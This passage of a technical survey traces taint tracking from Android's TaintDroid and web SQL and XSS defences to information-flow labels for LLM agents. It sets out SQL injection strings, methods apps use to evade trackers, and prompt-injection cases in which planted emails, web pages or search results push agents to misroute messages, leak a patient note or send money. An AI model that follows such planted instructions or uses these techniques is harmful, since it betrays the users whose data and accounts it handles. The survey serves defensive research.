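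Byte-level tags would keep the codes from tainting the rest of a message, and the researchers recommend them for such data. Apart from the IMSI, they saw no false positives from the shared message tag. A coarse label therefore did little harm as long as private data rarely shared a message with data that many programs needed.

### The cost in speed

The two papers give different figures for how much TaintDroid slows a phone down. Both used a benchmark that keeps the processor busy. TaintDroid lowered the score by 14% on Android 2.1 in the 2010 paper and by 32% on Android 2.3 in the 2014 paper.

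The main difference was a just-in-time compiler, which Google had added to Dalvik in Android 2.3. It translates frequently used bytecode into machine code while the app runs. This removes much of Dalvik's other work but not the work of updating tags, so tag updates make up a larger share of the work that remains. With the compiler switched off, the loss was 18%. TaintDroid with the compiler still scored three times as high as ordinary Android without it.

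Users would have noticed little of this, because most apps spend their time waiting for input. In the 2014 tests, TaintDroid added 12 milliseconds to opening an app and 26 milliseconds to setting up a phone call.

### Apps written to evade the tracker

TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows. When an app compares two values, Dalvik stores the outcome as 0, 1 or −1, and TaintDroid gives that outcome an empty tag even if one of the values was private. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app could therefore leak private data through implicit flows. They chose not to track implicit flows because that would have slowed the phone and caused widespread overtainting.

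The TaintDroid paper argues that an app that deliberately uses implicit flows to hide a leak shows malicious intent, and that inspecting its code might catch it. But legitimate programs also branch on private data, so the inspection would have to distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary programming. TaintDroid also loses track of data that leaves the phone. If an app sends a location to a server and the server sends it back, the location returns without a tag.

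In 2013, Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis for Protecting against Private Information* that evasion was practical, using a test app, ScrubDroid, that got private data past TaintDroid on Android versions 2.3 to 4.1.1. Some of the app's methods relied on gaps that a new version of TaintDroid could close, while others exploited limits of taint tracking in general. The researchers concluded that taint tracking can help developers examine their own software but will not stop a motivated attacker who writes the app.

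By 2014, other researchers had built TaintDroid into services that run unknown apps in a controlled environment to look for malware. Neuner, van der Veen and colleagues (2014) list DroidBox, Andrubis and AppsPlayground among them in *Enter Sandbox*. They found that many such services shared the same components, which left them open to the same methods of evasion.

### After Dalvik

In Android 5.0, Google replaced Dalvik with the Android Runtime (ART), which compiles an app's bytecode into machine code at installation, so the app runs without an interpreter. TaintDroid's rules were part of Dalvik's interpreter, so it could not support any version after Android 4.4. Developers soon began to drop support for older versions, and by 2016 Facebook's app required Android 5.0 or later.

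*TaintART* (Sun, Wei and Lui, 2016) moved the rules into the compiler. Its modified compiler inserts instructions into each app that update the labels, so the compiled app does its own tracking. *ARTist* (2016), a toolkit for adding code to apps through the same compiler, includes taint tracking as a case study.

TaintART also keeps its labels in a different place, a processor register. Registers are a small set of storage slots where the processor does its calculations, and it can reach them much faster than memory. TaintART reserves one 32-bit register for the labels of the values in the other registers. Copying a label from one value to another takes three short instructions and no access to memory. When the app moves a value to memory, its label moves there too.

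A single register can't hold a 32-bit tag for every value, so TaintART gives each value a two-bit label with one of four levels of sensitivity, from harmless data through device identifiers up to private content such as text messages and contacts. When an app combines two values, the result takes the higher level. The levels are ranked like military classifications, and they carry less information than TaintDroid's set of categories. If an app combines a device identifier with a text message, the label shows that the result is highly sensitive but not that it contains the identifier.

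The levels are enough for a simple policy that blocks leaks as well as reporting them. The prototype by Sun and colleagues records leaks at the lowest sensitive level, warns the user and replaces the data with random values at the middle level, and denies access at the highest level.

On a later run of the benchmark that Enck and colleagues used, TaintART scored about 14% lower than unmodified ART and about twice as high as ordinary Dalvik on Android 4.4. Work on taint tracking in general has also reduced its overhead. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead of around 9%, about a tenth of that of earlier trackers. The system analyses the program in advance and uses the processor's hardware to record selected parts of its execution.

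The change of compiler did not solve the problem of native code, because TaintART's compiler cannot add label instructions to an app's C and C++ libraries, which are already in machine code when the user installs the app. Sun and colleagues leave those libraries to other tools. They also say that TaintART cannot effectively track implicit flows, and aim only to follow common explicit flows and make evasion harder.

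## What is checked at the sink: taint tracking in web applications

TaintDroid could report every tainted value that left the phone, because it was built to detect private data sent over the network. A web application cannot block all tainted data, because visitors' names and search terms have to reach the database for the site to work. Web security researchers therefore needed a rule for what tainted data may do once it arrives.

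### Perl's taint mode

Perl, a scripting language common on early websites, has an optional taint mode that keeps one taint flag for each value. According to the Perl coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the program stops with a fatal error if a tainted value reaches certain operations, such as `system()`, which runs a command on the server.

To use outside input in such an operation, the programmer matches it against a pattern and extracts the part that matched. These two lines use a pattern from Perl's security documentation:

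```
1  $name =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/ or die "bad name";
2  $name = $1;
```

Line 1 stops the program unless the name contains only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots. The parentheses capture the matching text, which Perl stores in `$1` without a taint flag. Line 2 copies that text back into the variable, which now holds the same characters as before but is no longer tainted.

The pattern `/^(.+)$/`, which accepts any line of text, would also have removed the flag. The documentation warns that Perl does not check for this. The interpreter registers only that a match took place, which proves nothing about the data. Removing the flag is therefore an endorsement, which relies on the programmer's implicit promise that the extracted text is safe for whatever the program does next.

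Even the careful pattern only keeps out characters that have a special meaning to the shell, the program that interprets commands. It still accepts `-r`, and many command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. It would also accept either the manager's email address or a stranger's.

### A query labelled character by character

Perl's taint flag covers a whole value. If a program joins its own text and a visitor's text into one SQL query, the entire query becomes tainted, and the sink can only accept or refuse it. *Automatically Hardening Web Applications Using Precise Tainting* (Nguyen-Tuong, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2005) describes a modified PHP interpreter that labels each character separately. When a program extracts a substring, its characters keep their labels. For functions without such a precise rule, the interpreter taints the whole result if any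 argument is tainted.

A login query from Halfond, Orso and Manolios (2006), in *Using Positive Tainting and Syntax-Aware Evaluation to Counter SQL Injection Attacks*, shows why this helps. The program assembles the query from fixed text, a login name and a PIN. Here are an honest version and an attack, with a `u` under each character that came from the user and a dot under each character that the programmer wrote:

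```
SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pin=123
....................................uuu..........uuu

SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login='admin' --' AND pin=0
....................................uuuuuuuuu..........u
```

In the attack, the user types `admin' --` as the login name. The quotation mark closes the string early, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the PIN check. The database then returns the administrator's account.

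Just before the query reaches the database, a checker splits it into tokens and examines the labels of each one. For the attack, it finds the following:

| Part of the query | Written by | Role in SQL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login=` | programmer | keywords, names and an operator | allowed |
| `'` | programmer | opens the string | allowed |
| `admin` | user | content of the string | allowed |
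| `'` | user | closes the string | blocked |
| `--` | user | starts a comment | blocked |

Tainted characters may fill a quoted value or a number, but they may not form a keyword, an operator or a delimiter. A visitor can therefore search for "union", an SQL keyword, as long as the word stays inside the quotation marks. The name O'Brien would trigger the check in this program, because its apostrophe closes the string. Blocking that query does no harm, since the database would have rejected it as malformed.

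The two papers' rules differ slightly. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues' rule blocks tainted operators and keywords but allows tainted names, so a visitor could choose which column the database uses to sort its results. Halfond and colleagues' stated rule requires everything except strings and numbers to consist of trusted characters, so it would block the same query unless the developer had made an exception. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 10% but reported no tests against attacks and no count of false positives.

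### Labelling the trusted characters

A tracker that labels untrusted data needs a complete list of untrusted sources. At first, developers marked only what visitors typed as tainted. Attackers then sent malicious input through cookies and uploaded files, and later through server variables and the database.

Halfond and colleagues reversed the labels and called this positive tainting. Their tool for Java applications, WASP, marks the fixed strings in the program's own code as trusted and leaves everything else unmarked. Ordinary tainting misses attacks from any untrusted source that developers overlook. With positive tainting, overlooking a trusted source instead makes a legitimate query fail, probably during testing, and developers can then add the source to the list of trusted sources.

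WASP was tested on seven web applications, five of them commercial. A student who did not know the technique prepared the inputs. The attacks were based on 30 attack strings that had been used against similar applications, and the legitimate inputs deliberately included SQL keywords and quotation marks. Of 41,449 attacks, 12,616 succeeded against the unprotected applications. WASP blocked all of those and allowed all 5,602 legitimate requests. It added about 6% to the average time per request.

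This is strong evidence for one style of programming, in which queries are built from fixed strings and visitors' values, as they were in all seven applications. The method should produce no false positives for such queries. The tests also left out second-order attacks, in which malicious text is stored in the database and used in a later query. Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system that was not tested, stores parts of its queries in its database and so would need an exception. For such cases, WASP lets developers give database text its own label and a pattern that limits what the text may add to a query. In the Bugzilla example, the text may only add conditions on two named fields.

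The checker must also parse a query exactly as the database does. If the two interpret an unusual character encoding differently, the checker may approve a query that means something else to the database.

### Cleaning text for a particular sink

Many web applications clean visitors' text with a sanitiser, a function that removes or encodes dangerous characters. A tracker that removed the taint from all sanitised text would give wrong results whenever the sanitiser did not suit the sink, because SQL, HTML and shell commands have different special characters. Venema (2008) points out this difference in *PHP Tainted variables* when discussing PHP's input filters.

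A sanitiser can fail even within one language. PHP had an option called magic quotes that put backslashes before quotation marks in visitors' input. In the login query above, the PIN is not inside quotation marks, so an attacker can enter `0 OR 1=1`. Magic quotes leaves this input unchanged because it contains no quotation marks, and the query's condition becomes true for every user in the table. The character-level check would catch this attack because the keyword `OR` came from the user.

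Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues wait until the program prints the page to sanitize its HTML. By then the interpreter can determine which characters are tainted and whether they fall inside a tag. It leaves the programmer's text unchanged, but in tainted text it allows only markup known to be safe and removes or encodes the rest. For example, it can write `<` as `&lt;` so that the browser displays the character instead of starting a tag. Blocking only a list of forbidden tags would be less safe, because even the tag for bold text can carry a script that runs when the mouse passes over it. The stricter method sometimes suppresses harmless markup, but only in text from outside.

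### Planted scripts in the browser

If a site includes a visitor's text in a page without cleaning it, an attacker can plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS). The browser gives the script the same access as the site's own scripts, including to the cookies that keep a user logged in.

*Cross-Site Scripting Prevention with Dynamic Data Tainting and Static Analysis* (Vogt, Nentwich and colleagues, 2007) describes a modified Firefox that labels private data such as cookies and form entries. The browser asks the user before any script sends this data to another domain, without trying to distinguish injected scripts from the site's own. These confidentiality labels limit the damage after an injection has succeeded.

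The attacker writes the script, so the script can copy a cookie by branching on its value, as the phone apps that evaded TaintDroid did with their data. Vogt and colleagues therefore taint every value a script assigns inside a branch that depends on tainted data. They also use static analysis to find assignments in the branches the script does not take. Their browser detected known attacks on three popular web applications.

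It also raised many alerts on ordinary sites. In an automated crawl of 1,033,000 pages, 88,589 (8.58%) triggered a warning. Most of the flagged transfers went to companies that track visitors or sell advertising, and Google Analytics alone received 35,238. Fixed rules for the 30 most frequent destinations reduced the warnings to 13,964, or 1.35% of pages. Some of the remaining warnings concerned transfers between two domains of the same company. Others came from the strict treatment of branches, for example when a site set a cookie and read it back to check whether the browser accepted cookies. Most warnings correctly reported that private data was leaving, but as with TaintDroid, the labels could not show whether the transfer was an attack.

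### From 24 million flows to 6,167 vulnerabilities

In some XSS attacks, a script on the page reads part of the page's address and writes it into the page, without involving the server's code. An attacker only needs to send the victim a link containing malicious code. To find out how common this vulnerability was, Lekies, Stock and Johns (2013), in *25 Million Flows Later*, built taint tracking into Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on.

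Each character of a string has a one-byte label. Four bits identify which of 14 sources the character came from, and three more record which of the browser's standard encoding functions the page has applied to it. Encoding therefore does not remove the taint, and the researchers could decide later whether the encoding suited the sink.

They visited the home pages of the 5,000 most popular sites and the pages on the same domain to which these linked, 504,275 pages in all. The browser recorded more than 24 million flows from a source to a sink. Almost half ended in cookies, which do not run code directly. The researchers narrowed the flows down as follows:

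| Condition | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All recorded flows | 24,474,306 |
| The sink can run code directly | 4,948,264 |
| An attacker can set the source directly | 1,825,598 |
| The page has not applied a standard encoding that suits the sink | 313,794 |
| Duplicate attacks removed | 181,238 |
| The test attack ran | 69,987 |

The system generated each test attack from the text around the tainted characters. Suppose a page puts its address inside a quoted string in a JavaScript function, then passes the function's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. The attacker adds `";};` to the address to close the string and the function, then a command, then `//` to turn the rest of the line into a comment. The input `admin' --` closes a string and comments out the rest in the same way.

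Pages on one site often share code, so the researchers counted each flaw in a site's code once. This left 6,167 vulnerabilities on 480 of the 5,000 sites, or 9.6%. None were false positives, because the system reported a vulnerability only if its test code had run.

A flow shows that data from a source can reach a sink but, as *Riding out DOMsday* (2018) notes, not whether the programmer has sanitised the data. A page may use its own filter, which the label does not record. Changing the address to insert an attack may also make the server return a different page, without the vulnerable script. More than two million flows came from `window.name`, a property that other sites can set. Most were harmless, because programmers had accidentally used this property as their own variable and overwritten its content before using it.

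A failed test does not prove that a flow is safe either. Lekies and colleagues excluded data stored in cookies from their automatic tests, but found several exploitable cases of it by hand. They also found checks that failed in the same way as a careless Perl pattern. One script tried to extract the site's name from the address by taking everything between `www.` and `.com`. An attacker could append text ending in `.com` to the address, and the script would include that text in the name.

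Browsers also had filters that looked for XSS by comparing the text of a request with the page returned. The researchers had found attacks on 701 domains, inside and outside the top 5,000, and Chromium's filter left 300 of them vulnerable. It worked inside the HTML parser, so it never examined text that went straight to `eval`. Stock, Lekies and colleagues argue in *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* that string comparison approximates data flow too coarsely to stop attacks reliably.

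### Browser studies in 2025 and 2026, and Trusted Types

Recent studies have found far fewer of these vulnerabilities. In *You Get What You Sample*, Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026) used Foxhound, a version of Firefox with taint tracking, to examine the 500,000 most popular domains in autumn 2025. They confirmed vulnerabilities on 806 domains, about 0.16%. Among the top 10,000, the share was 0.2%.

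Part of the difference from 2013 comes from browsers, which now encode special characters in addresses before a script can read them. *DOM-XSS Detection via Webpage Interaction Fuzzing and URL Component Synthesis* (Sabino, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 44,480 pages. Foxhound confirmed 68 vulnerable flows with this encoding on and 347 with it off. The earlier study *Talking About My Generation* found 711 vulnerable domains among the top 100,000, but with the encoding off. The studies also chose and explored pages differently, so their percentages cannot be compared directly to measure a decline.

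Sabino and colleagues ran a second tracker, based on Chromium, on the same pages and recorded 15.6 million flows. Only 2,023 distinct flows carried unencoded text from the address to a sink that could run code, and 72 of these proved vulnerable. When the browser also clicked and typed like a user, the number of vulnerable flows rose to 83, because some vulnerable code runs only in response to a user's action.

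The two trackers agreed on 57 vulnerable flows. Chromium found 15 that Foxhound missed, and Foxhound found 11 that Chromium missed. The researchers examined five misses from each tracker and traced nine of the ten to undertainting and one to overtainting. Both trackers lost labels inside the browser even though their developers had access to its source code.

Trusted Types, a browser feature that a site can switch on, protects sinks without following labels through the page. When it is on, sinks such as `innerHTML`, which inserts HTML into a page, reject ordinary strings and accept only special objects, which a script creates by passing text through a function that the site has registered. As in positive tainting, text is untrusted unless something has marked it as trusted. But the browser does not check that the registered function makes the text safe, so a function that returned its input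 unchanged would defeat the protection. Sabino and colleagues warn in their conference slides that such sanitisers are hard to implement correctly.

### What would replace the grammar

The SQL check works because the database follows a fixed grammar. A checker that parses the query in the same way can determine each character's role before the query runs. Text inside a quoted string cannot act as an operator, whatever it contains. The programmer's fixed text also shows the query's intended structure. *Sound and precise analysis of web applications for injection vulnerabilities* can therefore define an attack as input that changes this syntactic structure. Shell commands and HTML have grammars too, although browsers accept so much malformed HTML that the boundary between data and syntax is harder to compute.

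An agent's context has no such grammar. A developer might try to supply one by placing each email between two delimiters and telling the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker could type the closing delimiter, just as the SQL attacker typed a quotation mark. Software can prevent that by removing the delimiter from incoming text or by choosing a random one that the attacker cannot guess. The delimiters then mark exactly where the email begins and ends, but a taint label would already record that. The model still processes the words between the delimiters in the same way as the rest of its context, and they can still change what it does next.

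Message roles have the same weakness. They mark whether text came from the user or from a tool, but the model receives them in the same string as everything else. A role affects the model's behaviour only as far as training has taught the model to follow it.

Training helps models resist planted instructions, but the Deep Research attack showed its limits: the model refused the first versions of the planted email, then followed a reworded one. The successful attacks of July 2026 suggest that training had still not produced a dependable boundary by then, though it may yet do so. Even if a model usually ignores planted instructions, an attacker has a reason to keep trying new wordings. That reason disappears when the text is a properly quoted string in a database query, because no rewording makes the database run the string's content.

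Even if a model reliably separated instructions from data, users would sometimes want it to act on the data. There is never a reason for a login page to treat a visitor's name as an operator in a query, but someone who asks an agent to follow an installation guide wants the guide to determine which commands the agent runs. The syntax of those commands cannot show whether the guide is genuine.

The output side is more promising because a tool call has a grammar. In `send_message(recipient, body)`, software can distinguish the recipient from the body as reliably as a database can distinguish a keyword from a string, and it could apply a different rule to each. To do so, it would need a record of where the characters in each argument came from. A PHP interpreter can keep that record because it copies and joins the strings itself. But when a model writes an email address, it generates new tokens,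 which have no label showing their source.

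## What a language model does to labels

The software around a language model has the output text and the label of every input message, but no record of how the model produced that text. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the join of all the labels in the model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule, conservative labelling, as the default for agents. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that work across many queries, applies it even to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.

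### Why the label covers the whole context

The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A label is sound only if it covers every input that influenced the value.
2. Any part of a model's context can influence any part of its output.
3. The output does not record which parts did.

It follows that, without further evidence about a particular output, the only sound label is the join of everything in the context.

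The standard of soundness comes from noninterference. Some trackers meet a weaker standard by following only explicit flows, which they can do because a program copies data with one kind of instruction and branches with another. A language model has no such division, because it uses the same kind of calculation over its whole context to copy an address or to choose between two.

A language model computes each new token from the context and the tokens it has already generated, so any message in the context can influence any argument of a tool call. Small details in a message can greatly change its effect. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested planted instructions on GPT-4o. A planted message that claimed to come from "the user" succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but the success rate fell to 23.2% when the message gave the wrong name for the user.

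A language model also leaves no record of which text led to a tool call. Suppose the outsider's email includes the manager's address and asks for the summary to be sent there. The model may request a message to the manager because of the user's request, the email or both, and the tokens are the same in each case. Matching text can suggest a source but cannot rule out another. Asking the model which messages it used does not settle the question, because it generates its answer from the same context. Attribution methods try to provide better evidence by estimating which inputs influenced an output.

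### Text that the model ignores

One objection is that models ignore much of what they read. If software could identify the ignored text, it could leave out that text's label.

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, measured how text inserted into a prompt relates to the model's output. They used 4,154 Python files from GitHub whose code inserts values, such as a user's question, into a written prompt and sends it to a language model. They had GPT-5.2 generate a plausible value for each insertion, reply to the completed prompt, and classify what had become of the value in the reply. This gave them 9,083 pairs of value and reply. In a sample of 200 pairs, the automatic classification agreed well with the researchers' own, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

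The classification has 24 categories in eight groups. They range from exact copying, through rewording, summary and reduction to a score or a yes-or-no decision, down to no visible trace. These are some of the categories:

| What became of the inserted value | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Its key terms reappear in reorganised text | 41.2% |
| It guides the generation of new content | 38.2% |
| The reply rewords it | 14.4% |
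| It has no observable effect ("Ignored") | 13.2% |
| It fills a slot in a template | 9.9% |
| The reply reduces it to a number | 5.8% |
| The reply summarises it | 5.0% |
| The reply reduces it to a yes-or-no decision | 3.8% |
| The reply copies whole phrases or sentences | 1.6% |

The shares overlap because 45.5% of the values fell into more than one category. Adding the cases in which the model refused or lacked the information or tools it needed brings the "blocked" share to 15.4%. "Blocked" here refers only to the value's content, since an inserted text that causes a refusal has still influenced the output.

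The objection is therefore right about a substantial minority of inputs, but a tracker could not safely drop their labels, because each classification is based on one plausible value and one reply. A customer's name may have no effect on an answer, but an instruction typed into the name field might change it completely. To remove the label safely, the tracker would need to know that no possible value could have changed the reply.

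In Xu and colleagues' security test, three reviewers looked at 353 pairs, each consisting of an inserted value and, in the same file, a dangerous operation such as running code or a database query. They judged whether an attacker with full control of the value could get content through the model to the operation. The earlier classification included "Ignored" for 49 of the pairs, and the reviewers judged that an attacker could get content through in seven of those.

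The test also gives an idea of how much overtainting comes from the model. Assuming that every value reached every operation caught all 110 real flows but raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31.2%. Leaving out the values that the model had apparently not used removed only 39 of the false alarms and missed two real flows. A second model then read the code to judge whether the reply ever reached the dangerous operation. This left two false alarms but missed 12 more real flows. Most of the false alarms in these programs came from ignoring the code after the model call. Checking that code would help less in an agent, because its software passes the model's output almost directly to a tool.

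### A native method that follows instructions

Enck and colleagues faced a similar problem with native methods on Android and used the same union rule. The rule labelled a native method's return value but missed any data that the method put into an object. It suits a model better in this respect, because a model call produces only a reply and the rule labels all of it.

For a native method, however, the union rule was only a fallback until someone wrote a profile of the method. *μDep* (2021) generates such profiles partly by experiment, changing a function's inputs and observing which outputs change. These profiles remain useful because the function stays the same whatever input it receives, as a cosine function does.

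Instructions in a model's input can change how other text in that input affects the output. Xu and colleagues give three prompts that might contain the same user text. One asks for a translation into French, another for a sentiment rating from 1 to 5, and another for Python code that answers the question. The translation keeps almost all of the text's content, the rating reduces it to one digit, and the third prompt turns it into a program. The prompt's author chose those uses, but a planted email can contain instructions too. Even if a developer profiled a model with ordinary emails and found that they never affected the recipient, an attacker could still write an email that did.

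A profile can change with the surrounding software, even for the same attack. Xu and colleagues examined six reproducible prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Before the fixes, the model used the attacker's text to generate actions. Afterwards, it ignored the text in five cases and refused in the sixth.

### Four effects of one email

The outsider's email in the running example could affect the agent in at least four ways. One possible defence is string tracking, which labels an argument as untrusted if it contains text from an untrusted message. The table compares string tracking with conservative labelling.

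| Effect of the email | String tracking | Conservative labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the attacker's address into `recipient` | catches it | catches it |
| The agent rewords a false claim from the email in `body` | misses it | catches it |
| The agent sends the summary to the wrong person in the user's address book | misses it | catches it |
| The agent never sends the summary | misses it | misses it |

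"Catches" here means that the affected argument gets an untrusted label. The software then blocks or allows the call according to its policy. A policy that allows untrusted text in the body would let the reworded claim through with its label.

Rewording easily defeats string tracking. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page whose hidden text tells a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in its memo. The memo then contains no exact passage for the tracker to match. Conservative labelling does not depend on the wording, so the memo still carries the web page's label.

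In the wrong-contact case, suppose the email claims that a colleague has taken over the project. The agent then copies that colleague's genuine address from the address book. String tracking finds a trusted source for every character of the address, much as the tracker in the earlier table lookup found an untainted jump address. But the email was in the context when the model chose the recipient, so conservative labelling marks the recipient as untrusted.

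The model's choice of tool looks like an implicit flow, which trackers for ordinary programs usually miss. But the model writes the tool's name as part of its output, so once the whole output carries the context's label, the name carries it too, and the software can check it before running anything. The tracker treats the model as one operation, from the context to the reply. Branches in the code around the model still need separate treatment. *SPA* keeps a label for the current position in the agent's plan, as Fenton's machine did for a program, and adds it to each result.

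Cai and colleagues describe a steered choice that they say label-based tracking misses. A poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an outside server instead of running code locally. The baseline they tested follows labels along known paths between tools. Under the rule of Costa and colleagues, however, the call would carry the search result's untrusted label, because the result was in the context when the model chose the tool. Even string tracking would detect this particular attack, because the attacker's web address appears in both the search result and the call. Cai and colleagues are right that a conservative label cannot show whether the search result caused the call, since the label would be the same if the model had ignored the result.

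An omission escapes both methods because there is no tool call to label or check. The email might claim that the manager already has the summary, and the agent might then stop without sending it. The software could show the user that the agent's final reply is labeled untrusted, but the label would not reveal that the summary was never sent. Costa and colleagues mention a variant in which an email tells the model to produce an empty summary, and the agent sends a blank message. A policy that required a trusted message body would block this message, but it would also block every legitimate summary of the emails.

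Fenton's program leaked a secret in a similar way, through an assignment that did not run. Denning addressed this by finding every variable that the skipped code could have changed. For a language model, the equivalent list would be useless because the model could have called any available tool with almost any arguments. Labels also cannot make an agent act.

Someone who can observe an agent's tool calls may learn something about a secret from which calls the agent makes and which it omits. Noninterference would rule this out, but enforcing it would essentially bar the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had called a tool that might read secrets. Costa and colleagues therefore prove explicit secrecy for their system instead.

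### The basic planner with taint tracking

Costa and colleagues add conservative labelling to the simplest kind of agent, which they call the basic planner. The software keeps the conversation history and a single label for all of it, ℓ. It normally treats the system message and the user's request as trusted and public, so ℓ starts at the bottom of the lattice. The loop then works as follows:

1. When a message with label m arrives, the software adds it to the history and sets ℓ := ℓ ⊔ m, the join of the two labels.
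2. If the message came from the user or a tool, the software sends the history to the model and gives the reply the label ℓ.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the software attaches the reply's label to the tool's name and to every argument. It then checks the call against the policy.
4. If the policy permits the call, the software runs the tool. The result gets the join of the labels on the call and on any stored data that the tool read.
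5. If the reply is ordinary text, the software returns it to the user with its label.

Here is what happens to the integrity labels in the email example:

| Event | Label of the event | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | trusted | trusted |
| The model requests `read_emails(number=3)` | trusted | trusted |
| The tool returns three emails, one from an outsider | untrusted | untrusted |
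| The model requests `send_message(recipient, body)` | untrusted, including both arguments | untrusted |

The introduction's rule for this tool allows an untrusted body but requires a trusted decision and recipient. The basic planner cannot satisfy this rule because both arguments come from the same reply and have the same label, even though the user supplied the manager's address. The software blocks the legitimate message for the same reason it would block one to the attacker. Under MITRE's low-water-mark rule, a program that reads an unreliable file permanently loses its integrity. The agent has the same problem because nothing in the loop lowers ℓ.

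### The AgentDojo benchmark

To measure the drawback, Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues created to test agents on ordinary tasks and on attacks. It simulates four environments: an office workspace (with email, a calendar and files), a Slack messaging service, a travel agency, and a bank. Each environment has a state, such as the contents of an inbox, which the agent's tools read and change. Placeholders in the state mark where an outsider could plausibly write, and each attack fills them with its own text.

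A user task is a request such as paying the bill in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. For each task, fixed code decides whether the agent completed it, mainly by inspecting the state before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

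The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The 97 user tasks and the original 27 injection tasks gave 629 test cases. The set of injection tasks has since grown. Costa and colleagues count 36, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives more than 900 pairs.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any injection task used it. If one attack came through the body of an email, for example, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. Their attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them.

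### Half the tasks for no injections

With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner without policy checks. With the checks, none did.

These figures leave out some cases that AgentDojo's own code counted as successful attacks. In some, the code counted a tool request that the policy had blocked. In others, the attacker achieved something the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event without participants. The rest only changed what the agent told the user, for instance by making it praise a particular destination. The zero therefore means that no attack caused an action the policy was meant to prevent. This result depends on complete labels. The researchers derived their labels from the benchmark's own attacks, so they could not miss a source that an attacker used, as a developer might in a real product.

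The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. It includes o1, a stronger reasoning model.

| Environment | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |
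| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |

Given the number of tasks in each environment, GPT-4o completed about 79 of the 97 tasks without checks and about 40 with them.

A better model may find a safer order of steps, but it cannot complete a task if the policy forbids a call that the task requires. In the Banking environment, the agent has to read the file that contains a bill in order to pay it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy allows `send_money` only from a trusted context. In the Slack environment, even channel names are untrusted, so an agent that lists the channels can no longer add anyone to one. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 did not help in either environment.

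Travel was the exception because of its tools. The policy let the agent send email or create calendar events in an untrusted context if everyone who would receive the information had permission to read it and the message contained no untrusted link. Many travel tasks used these tools and never broke the confidentiality rule, although booking a hotel did require a trusted context. There are only 20 travel tasks, so the increase from 70.0% to 73.0% is less than one task, and with o1 the completion rate fell by seven points. The increase is therefore not evidence that the checks helped the agent.

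The policy also left a gap in the travel environment. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing with a planted instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent can obey without calling a forbidden tool, since a recommendation is a reply to the user. Conservative labelling marks the reply as untrusted, but the experiment's policy checked only tool calls.

### Blocked calls and human approval

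Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, consider such comparisons uneven. In the experiment, a blocked call could make a task fail, while the agent without checks could make any call. Many real products ask the user before any consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically but requests approval for others. Labels could reduce the number of requests, because the software would need to ask only when a call violated the policy.

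Kolluri and colleagues found that basic label tracking cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by up to a third without lowering the completion rate. The count covers successful runs without attacks and assumes the user approves every request. It does not measure how well people would spot a malicious request among the remaining ones.

### Splitting the work among agents

If one shared history spreads labels too widely, a developer could divide the work among several agents, each with its own history. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated this without running a language model. Its main experiments used 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data, even just to pass it on, kept the label from then on. The paper measured the share of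 tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. That share is only a proxy for lost work, since a policy might permit some of those calls.

Labels spread less when agents could send results directly to the agents that needed them. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share was about five percentage points higher in a star-shaped system, where everything passes through a central agent, than with ideal connections. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But in a fully connected system, the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents.

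None of these designs stopped the steady spread of restrictive labels through a system, which Gregory and colleagues call label creep. Even with ideal connections, an agent that needs a sensitive result must accept the result's label, and under conservative labelling everything the agent produces afterwards also gets that label.

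## Estimating which input shaped a tool call

Labels would spread more slowly if the software could show that a reply did not depend on part of the context and so leave out that part's label. The framework of Costa and colleagues allows such narrower labels, but for simplicity they used the join of all the labels in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through a language model an open problem and proposes two approaches. One measures how much information an output carries about each input. The other removes or changes an input and observes how the agent's likely actions change.

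### Generating the answer again from fewer inputs

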